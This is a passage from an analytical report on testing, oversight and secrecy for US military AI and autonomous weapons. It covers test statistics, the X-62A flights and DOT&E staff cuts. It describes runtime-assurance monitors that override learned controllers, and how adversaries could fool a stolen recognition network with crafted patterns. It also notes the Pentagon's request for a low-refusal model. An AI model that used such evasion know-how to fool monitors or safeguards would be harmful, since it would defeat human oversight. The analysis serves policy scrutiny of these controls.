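Suppose an update lets the drone attack trucks it sees on the way home. Only one cell of the matrix changes, from "return" to "attack", but the drone can now fire anywhere along its route back to base. DOT&E can require tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The method works well here because a reviewer can see the dangerous change without reading any code.

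The matrix works less well for retraining. If engineers retrain the drone's recognition network on new pictures, the drone still transits, searches, attacks and returns under the same rules, so every cell stays the same. But the retraining changes which objects send the drone from "search" to "attack". The directive's general requirement to retest changes still applies, but the matrix doesn't show that this change might need a large test.

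AI tools increasingly write the updates as well. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires Pentagon developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers must record which models and significant datasets they used. Human approval is a reasonable requirement for code that a person can read, but it helps less with a retrained network, which no reviewer can usefully read. For AI-enabled capabilities generally, the instruction also requires performance checks before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. These requirements are probably more useful for weapons.

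### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a weapon fails in a fraction p of its engagements and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n clean trials can then ask how high p could be before such a good record became very unlikely. By the usual convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

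p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 50,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 34 | about 1,480 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 334 | about 150 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |

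Showing that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. If one trial fails, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to roughly 4,740 trials. After 100 trials without a failure, testers have shown only that the rate is below 1 in 34. This is an upper bound, not a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower.

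If a weapon fails in an average of 1 in every 1,000 engagements, an army that uses it in 50,000 engagements should expect 50 failures. The same weapon would have about a 90% chance of completing a 100-trial test without a failure (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), so a test of ordinary size would probably miss the problem even if it were run honestly and competently.

Fielding such a weapon may still be justified, for two reasons. First, many failures are harmless, as when the drone overlooks a truck and flies home, so testers can save their largest samples for the failures that kill the wrong people. Second, armed forces have long fielded missiles after far fewer than 2,995 live shots, because engineers understand rocket motors and fins well enough to calculate how a missile will behave between the conditions they tested. There is usually no comparable theory for a neural network, so its behaviour between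 tested conditions is harder to calculate. Poor understandability does the most damage here, because it forces testers to rely on counting failures in trials.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and resemble future engagements. Neither assumption fully holds on a test range. If the drone makes 3,000 passes over the same ten trucks, its testers learn little about how it would respond to other trucks.

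When conditions change, a weapon can make far more errors than its tests suggest. Suppose the drone never makes a mistake in clear air but attacks the wrong vehicle in one of every 20 engagements in fog. Its testers run 2,995 trials in clear desert air and see no failures. The army then sends it to a river valley where a third of engagements take place in fog. The overall error rate is now 1 in 60, so 50,000 engagements would produce about 833 wrong attacks. The test had seemed to rule out more than 50, but that limit, though calculated correctly, applied only to the desert conditions.

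An adaptive enemy is a harder problem than bad weather because it looks for weaknesses. A failure rate is an average over many situations, and the enemy has some choice over which of them occur. If the drone ignores trucks under one unusual pattern of netting, it might fail once in 10,000 trials on the range, but once the enemy notices, it will put that netting on every truck. No number of randomly chosen trials can bound the failure rate against an enemy who deliberately chooses the hard cases.

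After a software update, the 2,995 clean trials strictly speaking count only for the old version. A range that managed 50 trials a day would need 60 days to repeat them, and the enemy may change its camouflage before then. Testers can reuse some of the old evidence by running recorded sensor data through both versions and examining every case where the outputs differ. This takes little effort and catches many accidental changes. But it can find only changes that show up in the recordings, so it is little help in judging how the software handles the new netting that prompted the update.

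### Getting more out of limited testing

Testers can use their trials more efficiently by varying several conditions together according to a plan, a method called design of experiments. Six conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and jammed or unjammed, have 64 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 can often show which conditions matter most. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends such methods for this reason. These methods can show that fog is a problem, for example, but they don't reduce the number of trials needed to rule out a rare failure within one condition.

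**Simulation** makes large numbers of trials possible. A computer can run 30,000 engagements without using up a missile or endangering anyone, and it can include attacks that no range could safely stage. DOT&E says that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible. But 30,000 simulated trials without a failure put a bound on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulated fog is slightly wrong, every trial shares the error. DOT&E therefore wants testers to compare a simulation's predictions with physical tests continuously, using proper statistics. In fiscal 2025 it rejected planning documents that did not provide resources for this checking. Simulation is probably more trustworthy for a drone's flight, where the physics is familiar, than for what a camera sees on a muddy road.

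In **adversarial testing**, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail, using decoys, altered markings, jamming or cyberattacks. Because the team targets likely weaknesses, it may find in a week a failure that random trials would take years to reach. The results can prove that a weakness exists, but they don't show how often the weapon will fail in use. An attack may also fail only because the team lacked time or imagination. DOT&E lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers among the limitations of recent tests.

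**Runtime assurance** is meant to limit what an unexpected output can do, because testers will not find everything. A learned controller runs the vehicle most of the time. A much simpler program monitors it and, if the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Engineers don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe in every situation, as long as the monitor intervenes in time and the backup works.

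If a drone flies at 30 metres per second and needs five seconds to turn round, the monitor has to act at least 150 metres before the edge of the permitted area. If it acts much earlier, it will keep interrupting flights that would have stayed inside the area. American F-16s already carry a similar system, which overrides the pilot rather than a neural network. It predicts whether the jet is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not react, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

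Runtime assurance is the most promising of these remedies for movement, because "stay inside this area" and "do not hit the ground" are rules that a simple monitoring program can check with reliable sensors. To enforce "do not attack a civilian truck", however, the monitor would have to recognise a civilian truck, which is the same hard problem that required a learned system in the first place. A monitor can't check whether the target is the right one, but it can limit the damage from a mistake by restricting where, when and how often a weapon fires.

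### The X-62A

The best-known test of a learned controller in a dangerous setting used the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, used the aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the algorithms went from simulated dogfights to flying the real jet in less than three years, with the first flights in early December 2022.

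The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the director of research at the Air Force Test Pilot School described the aircraft as an entire simulator laboratory crammed into an F-16. Engineers reprogrammed the AI agents almost daily during the three periods of flying. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, they made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, the AI flew the X-62A in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA calls the first such test in the air. The combat manoeuvres continued in 2024.

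Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor it and switch between AI agents. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The pilots provided a human form of runtime assurance, because they could have taken over before a software error caused a crash. This allowed the engineers to try software they couldn't fully verify beforehand.

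Officials declined to say how often the AI won. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the purpose was to establish a way to test such agents safely (Defense One, 2024). The programme succeeded by that standard and is good evidence that engineers can change a learned controller very quickly without losing an aircraft.

The 21 flights are much weaker evidence about how reliable the controllers were. Even if they had been independent trials of one program, a perfect record would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 13% per flight. They did not all test the same program, because nearly 5,000 lines of code changed per flight on average. A flight can contain many separate manoeuvres, which helps somewhat, but they share a pilot, weather conditions and a software version, so they are not independent. The backup would also be hard to copy in an operational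 drone, which has no cockpit and may have no radio link.

### Failures that tests caught

Operational tests regularly find serious problems in weapons of all kinds. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems, and found four effective (36%), four partly effective and three ineffective. It had judged 53% of systems effective over the previous nine years, but with so few systems in 2025, the drop could easily be chance. It also judged three of 13 systems suitable for use in the field, based on factors such as reliability, safety and training. Common problems included immature software, lost network connections, weak defences against cyberattack and poor operator controls.

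Most of these systems are not autonomous weapons, so the figures can't show how often autonomy fails. They do show that a weapon can get far into development with faults that a realistic test will expose. DOT&E also rated the tests themselves, and found 16 of 26 fully adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Some fell short because the test range could not reproduce realistic conditions, or because the version tested differed from the one troops received. The share of tests rated less than fully adequate was similar to that of the previous nine years.

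The US Navy's trials of drone boats in 2025 gave a more direct example. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled during a test off California in July, and that another had hit it, ridden up over its deck and fallen back into the water. In a separate trial some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to a mix of human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

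Separate tests of the boat and the autonomy software might well have missed a fault in the communication between them, so these trials support the directive's emphasis on testing complete systems. However, the directive did not apply to the boats if they were unarmed. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. The pause was a sensible first response, but it doesn't show whether anyone found and fixed the fault.

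The collisions are better evidence that the tests were useful than that the technology is hopeless, since an accident in a trial does less harm than the same accident beside a crewed warship in wartime. But trials can also endanger people, as they did the captain who went overboard. The safety rules that protect people make some tests less realistic, and DOT&E lists safety restrictions among the limits on its evidence.

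### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun called the Sergeant York did badly in tests. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. This arrangement is meant to have someone outside a weapon programme judge its test results, because the people who run the programme want it to succeed.

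On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The order reduced the testing office's staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. It also says the change would save more than $300 million a year.

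*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. (The Warren letter cites GAO for a higher starting figure, 126, and the same low of 30.) The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four and had regained only one by January.

The office's list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says it reviewed the list against set criteria and merged some entries to match how it supervised the programmes, so not all of the drop is lost scrutiny. But the watchdog group POGO points out in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the removals included operational testing of the Army's new rifle, a well-known programme.

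Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months, when work stopped on a support contract. The warning came from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and it described a risk rather than a known faulty weapon. Still, an office that loses this many specialists will probably supervise tests less well. Expertise is particularly important in testing learned systems, because someone has to notice, for example, that 3,000 passes over the same ten trucks are not 3,000 independent trials.

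The Pentagon has a reasonable case that the old process needed reform. An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, found that the department's test policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. DOT&E's annual report calls for combining the manufacturer's tests, developmental tests and operational tests, which would avoid duplication and find faults while they are cheap to fix. Earlier and more frequent testing would also suit software that changes every few weeks. But these reforms don't obviously require fewer independent testers. Combined testing may need more of them, because the evaluators would rely more on data from the company selling the weapon.

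Former senior defence officials also said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. It is unclear how much the cuts sped up fielding. According to the Warren letter, the department had given no analysis to justify them as of May 2026.

Fast purchasing routes are especially worrying for autonomous weapons because the armed forces want many new drones quickly. The "middle tier" route is for prototypes and equipment that a service hopes to field within a few years. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Staff also told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests of an autonomous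 weapon bought this way, but the service that wants the weapon would mostly oversee those tests itself.

Congress objected to the cuts early but did not reverse them. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee noted an increasing need for independent testing and asked Hegseth to explain the cuts (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The defence act for fiscal 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The Pentagon's next budget request still proposed a two-thirds cut for 2027, according to Arms Control Today.

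In June 2026, a draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have given the office $127.4 million. If $300 million was nearly 80% of the old budget, the old budget was about $375 million, and the House draft would provide about a third of that. The draft therefore looks more like acceptance of the two-thirds cut than resistance to it, though this is a rough inference from rounded figures. The Senate's version was still in committee in November.

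By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's public reports from open access on its website. An official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Critics called the removal part of a wider effort to reduce oversight, and according to the Warren letter, the law requires an unclassified version.

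The December text of the 2027 defence policy bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a section headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation; availability of annual reports". This is probably a response to Hegseth's reorganisation of the test office, which eliminated the senior civilian deputies who had given it more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Another heading covers a repository for test data, which might prevent a repeat of the two-month loss of access. Restoring the deputies would give the office more influence in disputes over weapons, but would not by itself replace the specialists who used to supervise the tests.

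## What secrecy does to the safety of military AI

Secrecy restricts who can reach a military AI system and who can learn about its faults, but it puts almost no limit on what the system may decide. It improves safety by keeping thieves and hackers away from the software, but it also shuts out many of the people who might notice that the software is dangerous. The test reports that the Pentagon took off its website in 2026 were unclassified, and much of what the US military knows about its weapons was never public.

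### How classified development works

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do. Leaking Confidential information could damage national security, leaking Secret information could damage it seriously, and leaking Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave" damage. To see classified information, people need a clearance for its level, which they get after a background investigation. They also need a work-related reason to see it, called a "need to know". An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read the test results of a Top Secret drone.

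A special access programme adds another barrier. Its managers keep a list of the people who may see its information, and they must "read in" each newcomer by giving them a security briefing and adding them to the list. The Pentagon reserves these programmes for its most sensitive projects, such as early stealth aircraft, and sometimes keeps even a programme's existence secret.

Classified software runs on networks that have no open connection to the public internet. The US military has separate networks for Secret and Top Secret material, and special access programmes often have their own. Data moves between them through guarded gateways or on disks that staff inspect.

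Before a program may run on one of these networks, an official must sign an "authorisation to operate". The program's owners list its security controls, such as who can log in and how it records their actions. An assessor checks the controls, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process mainly assesses whether the software could leak or damage information. It isn't designed to test whether a recognition program can tell a military truck from a civilian one, so an authorisation is weak evidence that the program is safe to use in a weapon.

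### What secrecy restrains

Isolation mostly limits who can reach a system. A hacker can't send it instructions over the internet, and a malfunctioning program has fewer ways to affect the outside world. But isolation doesn't stop a program from recommending the wrong target to people on the same network. The truck-hunting drone is about as isolated as software can be when its radio is off, and it still picks its own targets.

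If the military uses a **fixed version** of a program, which nobody can alter after testing, the test results continue to apply, at least under the tested conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon could test its models before deployment, and that Anthropic had no "kill switch" for them and no visibility into them afterward, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The White House made part of this arrangement general policy in NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum on military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

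This is probably the most useful restraint of the group for predictability, although a frozen program keeps its faults as well as its virtues.

**Slow updates** have a more mixed effect on safety. When national security staff get a model later than the public does, millions of ordinary users can discover its faults before the military relies on it, but repairs and replacements also arrive late. NSPM-11 gave agencies until early October 2026 to revise their buying procedures to close this gap.

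One example is the Pentagon's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. After an order of February 27, the defence secretary called for a transition of up to six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Eight months after the order, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Security approval is probably not the only reason for the delay, because staff had also built the models into important work. Still, the Pentagon might have faced much the same delay if it had wanted to remove a model because of a dangerous fault.

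Protecting a weapon's software from theft affects how often the weapon will fail against an enemy. Someone who steals a copy of a drone's recognition network can run it on an ordinary computer, try thousands of paint patterns on pictures of trucks, and calculate which small changes cause the most recognition errors. Without a copy, the enemy has to learn from the drone's behaviour in combat, perhaps one attack at a time. Random trials can't bound the failure rate against an enemy who chooses the hard cases, so keeping the network secret may be worth more than a large number of extra tests.

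Secrecy only partly protects a military AI system from enemy attempts to fool it. Patterns that fool one network often fool others trained for the same job, so an enemy can develop them on a substitute. An enemy may also be able to extract the software from a drone that crashes in its territory, unless the drone's anti-tamper measures hold.

### Why officials keep failures secret

If testers published the drone's blind spot for one pattern of netting, they would show the enemy how to defeat the drone. They could instead tell only the engineers, who might need months to retrain the network and test it again.

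Officials also worry about harmless facts that become harmful in combination. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes this "aggregate" effect in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). An adversary might work out something sensitive from many pieces of declassified data. AI tools presumably make this easier, which somewhat supports the official who defended removing the test reports on similar grounds.

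Secrecy doesn't have to prevent review. The Pentagon's test office, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office all have staff with clearances, and a cleared tester can examine a secret weapon as thoroughly as a public one. This is the best argument for the existing system, but it holds only if officials give those staff access and the people in charge pay attention to what they find.

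Much of the useful information about testing could be public without giving away a weakness. Outsiders could better judge how far to trust a clean test record if they knew the number of trials, the climates they covered and how independent the testers were. An enemy would learn little about the system's weaknesses from these facts. NSPM-11 comes close to this idea when it orders standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels", with a review before publication "where appropriate". If the methods become public while specific results remain secret, outside experts could at least criticise the methods.

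### How secrecy can hide faults

Secrecy reduces safety most simply by limiting how many people look for problems. If a competent reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a particular fault in a recognition program, three reviewers working independently would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), while twelve would all miss it about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). A special access programme excludes most outsiders, and adding nine insiders would help less than these figures suggest because their mistakes would overlap.

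Secrecy can also prevent one programme from learning what another has discovered. Two services could buy the same recognition software for two secret drones. If the first service finds that the software mistakes trees for vehicles in autumn, the second may have to discover this for itself, because nobody there has access to the first drone's results.

Pentagon leaders accept that this kind of separation does harm. In an October 2026 memo that Lawrence reported on, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". An earlier Air Force notice described frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Wallin agreed that over-classification was a problem and noted that it can keep information from allies who need it. Neither Feinberg nor Wallin specifically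 discussed accidents or failed tests, but there is no obvious reason why information about those would be exempt from the same problems.

Feinberg's remedy is a trial of AI tools that classify information, a job historically reserved for designated officials. The tools could free useful test data, or, as Wallin warned, they could misclassify information faster than people do. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to start exchanging data and AI models across their separate networks. That should help them learn from each other's failures, but if many agencies adopt the same model, they will also share any undetected fault in it.

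Suppliers also have a limited view of how their models behave on isolated networks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can collect error reports and issue a correction within hours. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out that on an isolated network, the barriers that keep out an attacker can also prevent the supplier from fixing bugs or harmful behaviour. Anthropic had an interest in stressing its lack of control, because the government had accused it of being a supply-chain risk, but its claim fits what engineers would expect of an isolated network. According to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, Anthropic had earlier asked the Pentagon how it was using the models.

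This problem is easier to fix than the others because the military could send examples of failures to the company's cleared engineers. But military staff must first recognise an answer as a failure, which is hard when the company knows far more about the model than they do.

The public learns even less, and classification is only part of the reason. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the US military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the article, had to sue under the freedom of information law to get the records, even though they were presumably unclassified, since that law exempts properly classified material. A low refusal rate could be reasonable for soldiers whose legitimate questions about explosives an ordinary chatbot would reject. But it also removes a possible safeguard,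 and outsiders could not discuss that choice until they knew about it.

### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth attack aircraft that the US Navy planned to fly from its carriers. It wasn't an autonomous weapon, but official inquiries documented unusually well how secrecy affected its oversight. The A-12 was a special access programme from the beginning. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the contract to develop it, with a ceiling of $4.777 billion above which they would have to pay any costs themselves.

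Wayne Abba worked in the Pentagon office that routinely analysed the costs of large contracts. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026), Abba recalls that classification kept the office from doing this for the A-12. The contractors sent cost reports to the Navy every month, and the Navy forwarded them each quarter to the defence secretary's staff, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Special access rules applied there too, so the analysts whose job was to read such reports could not see them, even though the reports were in their own organisation.

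On March 26, 1990, during a review of major aircraft, the office finally got access. Its head, Gary Christle, compared the A-12's figures with those of earlier aircraft at similar stages. Within a day or two, he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. Christle told investigators that the evidence was easy to see in the reports.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney nevertheless told Congress on April 26 that the programme would continue, and identified no obstacle to finishing development under the existing contract. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that they would exceed the contract ceiling by more than they could absorb, that the first flight would be late and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the department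 had spent about $3 billion on it, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991).

The inquiries criticised how security rules had affected oversight. In January 1990, government cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant and had to hand their notes to the company for a security check before they left. The company lost one set, then concluded that the notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the check appeared to follow the rules but objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work. The Inspector General also recommended that the defence secretary look at oversight of special access programmes in general. According to Abba, the Navy's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, recommended that the department resolve any gaps in oversight caused by security requirements.

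Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) listed "excessive secrecy" among four causes of the A-12 programme's failure. It reported that the programme had kept senior officials' staff away, abandoned standard reporting procedures and passed on information verbally, though the monthly cost reports seem to have continued as normal.

There is also good evidence that secrecy was not the main cause, and that giving more people clearances would not have solved the problem. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. People with access had raised the alarm before Christle did. A Navy cost analyst noted a possible overrun of about $200 million in July 1989, and in October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. The comptroller's warning never reached the deputy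 secretary, because the Navy secretary and the acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed with it. Abba adds that one admiral suppressed bad news about costs to help the programme win approval.

Even so, secrecy delayed Christle's analysis, perhaps by many months, and made it easier to dismiss. Navy officials found his presentation "compelling" but pointed out that he had only just gained access and lacked detailed knowledge of the programme. Betti called him a "new kid on the block" and relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. Christle's office had studied weapon costs since the 1970s, and he was new to the A-12 only because the security rules had kept him out. A reviewer admitted late may therefore have less influence as well as less time.

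The case gives some support to both sides. One cleared analyst needed only a day or two to find a billion-dollar problem, so review inside a secret programme can work very well. But officials gave him access more than two years into the contract, and his superiors then did little with what he found.

Late review would probably be worse for a weapon that uses machine learning. Christle could compare the A-12 with records of many earlier aircraft, and the warning signs were already in the monthly figures. A reviewer who joined a secret drone programme just before fielding would have fewer comparable systems to go by, and might need weeks of new trials to find a fault that the programme's own testers had missed. A cost overrun also comes to light eventually because the money runs out, whereas a rare targeting error could remain hidden until the weapon was in combat.

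### What reaches Congress

The A-12 also shows that a defence secretary who has not understood a problem can give Congress bad information about it. Since 2023, Congress has passed three laws that require the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service summarises all three.

| Defence act for | What the Pentagon must report | When |
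|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, exempted by waiver, are reviewing or did not approve | Every year, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Each waiver of the directive, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

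These duties are a real improvement on 2019, when outsiders had only a remark from the Pentagon to go on. The list of weapons that officials did not approve could be especially valuable, because it would show whether the senior review ever stops anything. The 2026 act also added legal reviews to the annual reports, as the text in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* shows. (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws.)

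Congress must be notified within 30 days if senior officials waive a weapon's review, but a weapon they approve through the ordinary review in January need not appear in a report until the end of December. A waiver deserves faster notice because it removes a safeguard. In either case, the committees may learn of the decision only after troops have the weapon.

The annual reports also leave out much of what a safety inspector would want. The text in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* calls for lists and dates, but not test results, accidents or near misses. A weapon that can choose its own targets might not appear at all if the military classes it as semi-autonomous, because it never needed the senior review.

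No annual report appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the first was due almost a year ago. DefenseScoop (2024) described the bill's requirement for an unclassified report as notable for public transparency. But the law only requires the Pentagon to submit the report to the committees, which don't have to publish it even if it is unclassified. The Pentagon may also put sensitive entries in a classified annex. The first report could have been late, or its unclassified part could have listed no weapons, but outsiders can't tell. The simplest remedy would be for the committees to publish whatever unclassified text they have.

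For an especially sensitive special access programme, the defence secretary can leave information out of the ordinary reports to Congress and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. These lawmakers can ask hard questions, but they have little chance to consult independent experts about the answers.

NSPM-11 may have created another gap. It ordered a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues" by September 3, 2026, which is also the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09. The public text doesn't describe what the annex covers, and the White House does not appear to have announced whether it is finished. The annex might cover routine matters such as where computers are located, or it might contain rules on when the military may use autonomous weapons.

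If the annex does contain such rules, the 30-day notice might not apply. The notice requirement covers changes to the directive, and a presidential annex could change how officials apply the directive without changing its text. The committees could still ask for the annex, and an administration that wanted their support would have good reason to share it. But the committees would then be relying on the administration's cooperation rather than on the reporting law.

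## Why armed forces hesitate to field systems they cannot predict

Even if no law or review stops a dangerous weapon, the soldiers who would have to use it may not want it. This reluctance has held back several weapons, though usually along with cost, changed needs or the culture of a particular service. It also protects an army's own troops better than it protects civilians.

### The self-restraint argument

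Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, that unreliable or unsafe weapons by definition don't work well. He adds that commanders and operators have strong reasons to get them right because their lives depend on it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Army of None* (2018) that armed forces may not trust a weapon with much freedom because target-recognition software has been fairly simple.

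Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. An unpredictable weapon imposes costs on the force that uses it.
2. The people who decide whether to use the weapon bear those costs.
3. They therefore refuse to use it, or use it only where they can foresee what it will do.
4. The service notices, and stops buying weapons that its own commanders won't use.

The most serious risk is fratricide, or killing one's own side. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that autonomous weapons could do this at a high tempo, repeating a mistake before anyone intervenes. An unpredictable weapon also makes operations harder to plan. A company can't safely advance through a valley if a munition still searching there might mistake its trucks for the enemy's. Commanders also have less control, because an order is of little use if they can't tell what will follow from it. Finally, the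 officer who launched the weapon has to answer for what it did. Horowitz relies on this last point when he says he is not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, because a responsible human would have to activate it and would be accountable if it went wrong. He allows that some other militaries may be less careful.

Horowitz helped write the American rules, so he has some reason to think well of them, but he also knows the Pentagon better than most of its critics do. He applies the same reasoning to large language models. He agrees with Anthropic that they are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and doubts that a weapon that relied on one would pass the Pentagon's own review.

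If the argument is right, armed forces can be expected to accept autonomy in simple surroundings under close supervision and avoid it in weapons that search widely. The evidence in *Army of None* mostly fits this prediction. At least 30 countries had automatic defences for ships, bases or vehicles, while weapons that searched for targets on their own were rare. The American HARM missile, which attacks radars, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to aim it at a radar they already know about. Israel's Harpy does not fit the prediction, since it can search for two and a half hours and Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought it. Its buyers may have worried less because a radar transmitter can be detected by its own signal and is usually military, although Horowitz points out that one could be on the roof of a hospital.

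A pattern like this can have several causes, so it helps to look at individual weapons.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

According to Scharre, the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was the first operational fully autonomous weapon. A ship or submarine would launch it over the horizon towards a place where Soviet ships might be. The missile would then fly a search pattern and attack if it detected the radar signature of a Soviet ship. The Navy kept it in service from 1982 to 1994 but never fired it in combat.

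The missile could fly further than the launching ship's sensors could detect, so the first sighting had to come from something else, such as a helicopter or patrol aircraft. Suppose the enemy ship sails at 30 knots and the missile takes half an hour to arrive. The ship may by then be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where the aircraft saw it, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the radius grows to 45 nautical miles and the area to about 6,400 square nautical miles. The missile would have nine times as much sea to search, with perhaps nine times as many merchant ships in it, and it could not accurately tell a merchant ship from a warship.

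Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in any smaller conflict an officer was unlikely to get approval to launch.

This is good evidence of distrust, though it comes from one officer's recollection. McGrath also disliked the waste. A missile that found no target was lost, the Navy did not have many, and, as he put it, "I may have to fight tomorrow". Even a missile that could perfectly tell targets apart would have been lost if it found none. The timing of the missile's retirement suggests a third influence, because its main target had disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

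Distrust therefore better explains why officers would rarely have fired the missile than why the Navy retired it. The Navy kept the weapon for 12 years despite the reluctance McGrath describes, which counts against the fourth step of the argument. A service can keep a weapon that its officers don't want to use, and the weapon is then available when a war makes them less reluctant.

McGrath most wanted a future missile to have a data link, so that the crew could send it new information about the target during flight. Later land-attack Tomahawks have one. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the Navy has been developing a new anti-ship version with a seeker for finding ships.

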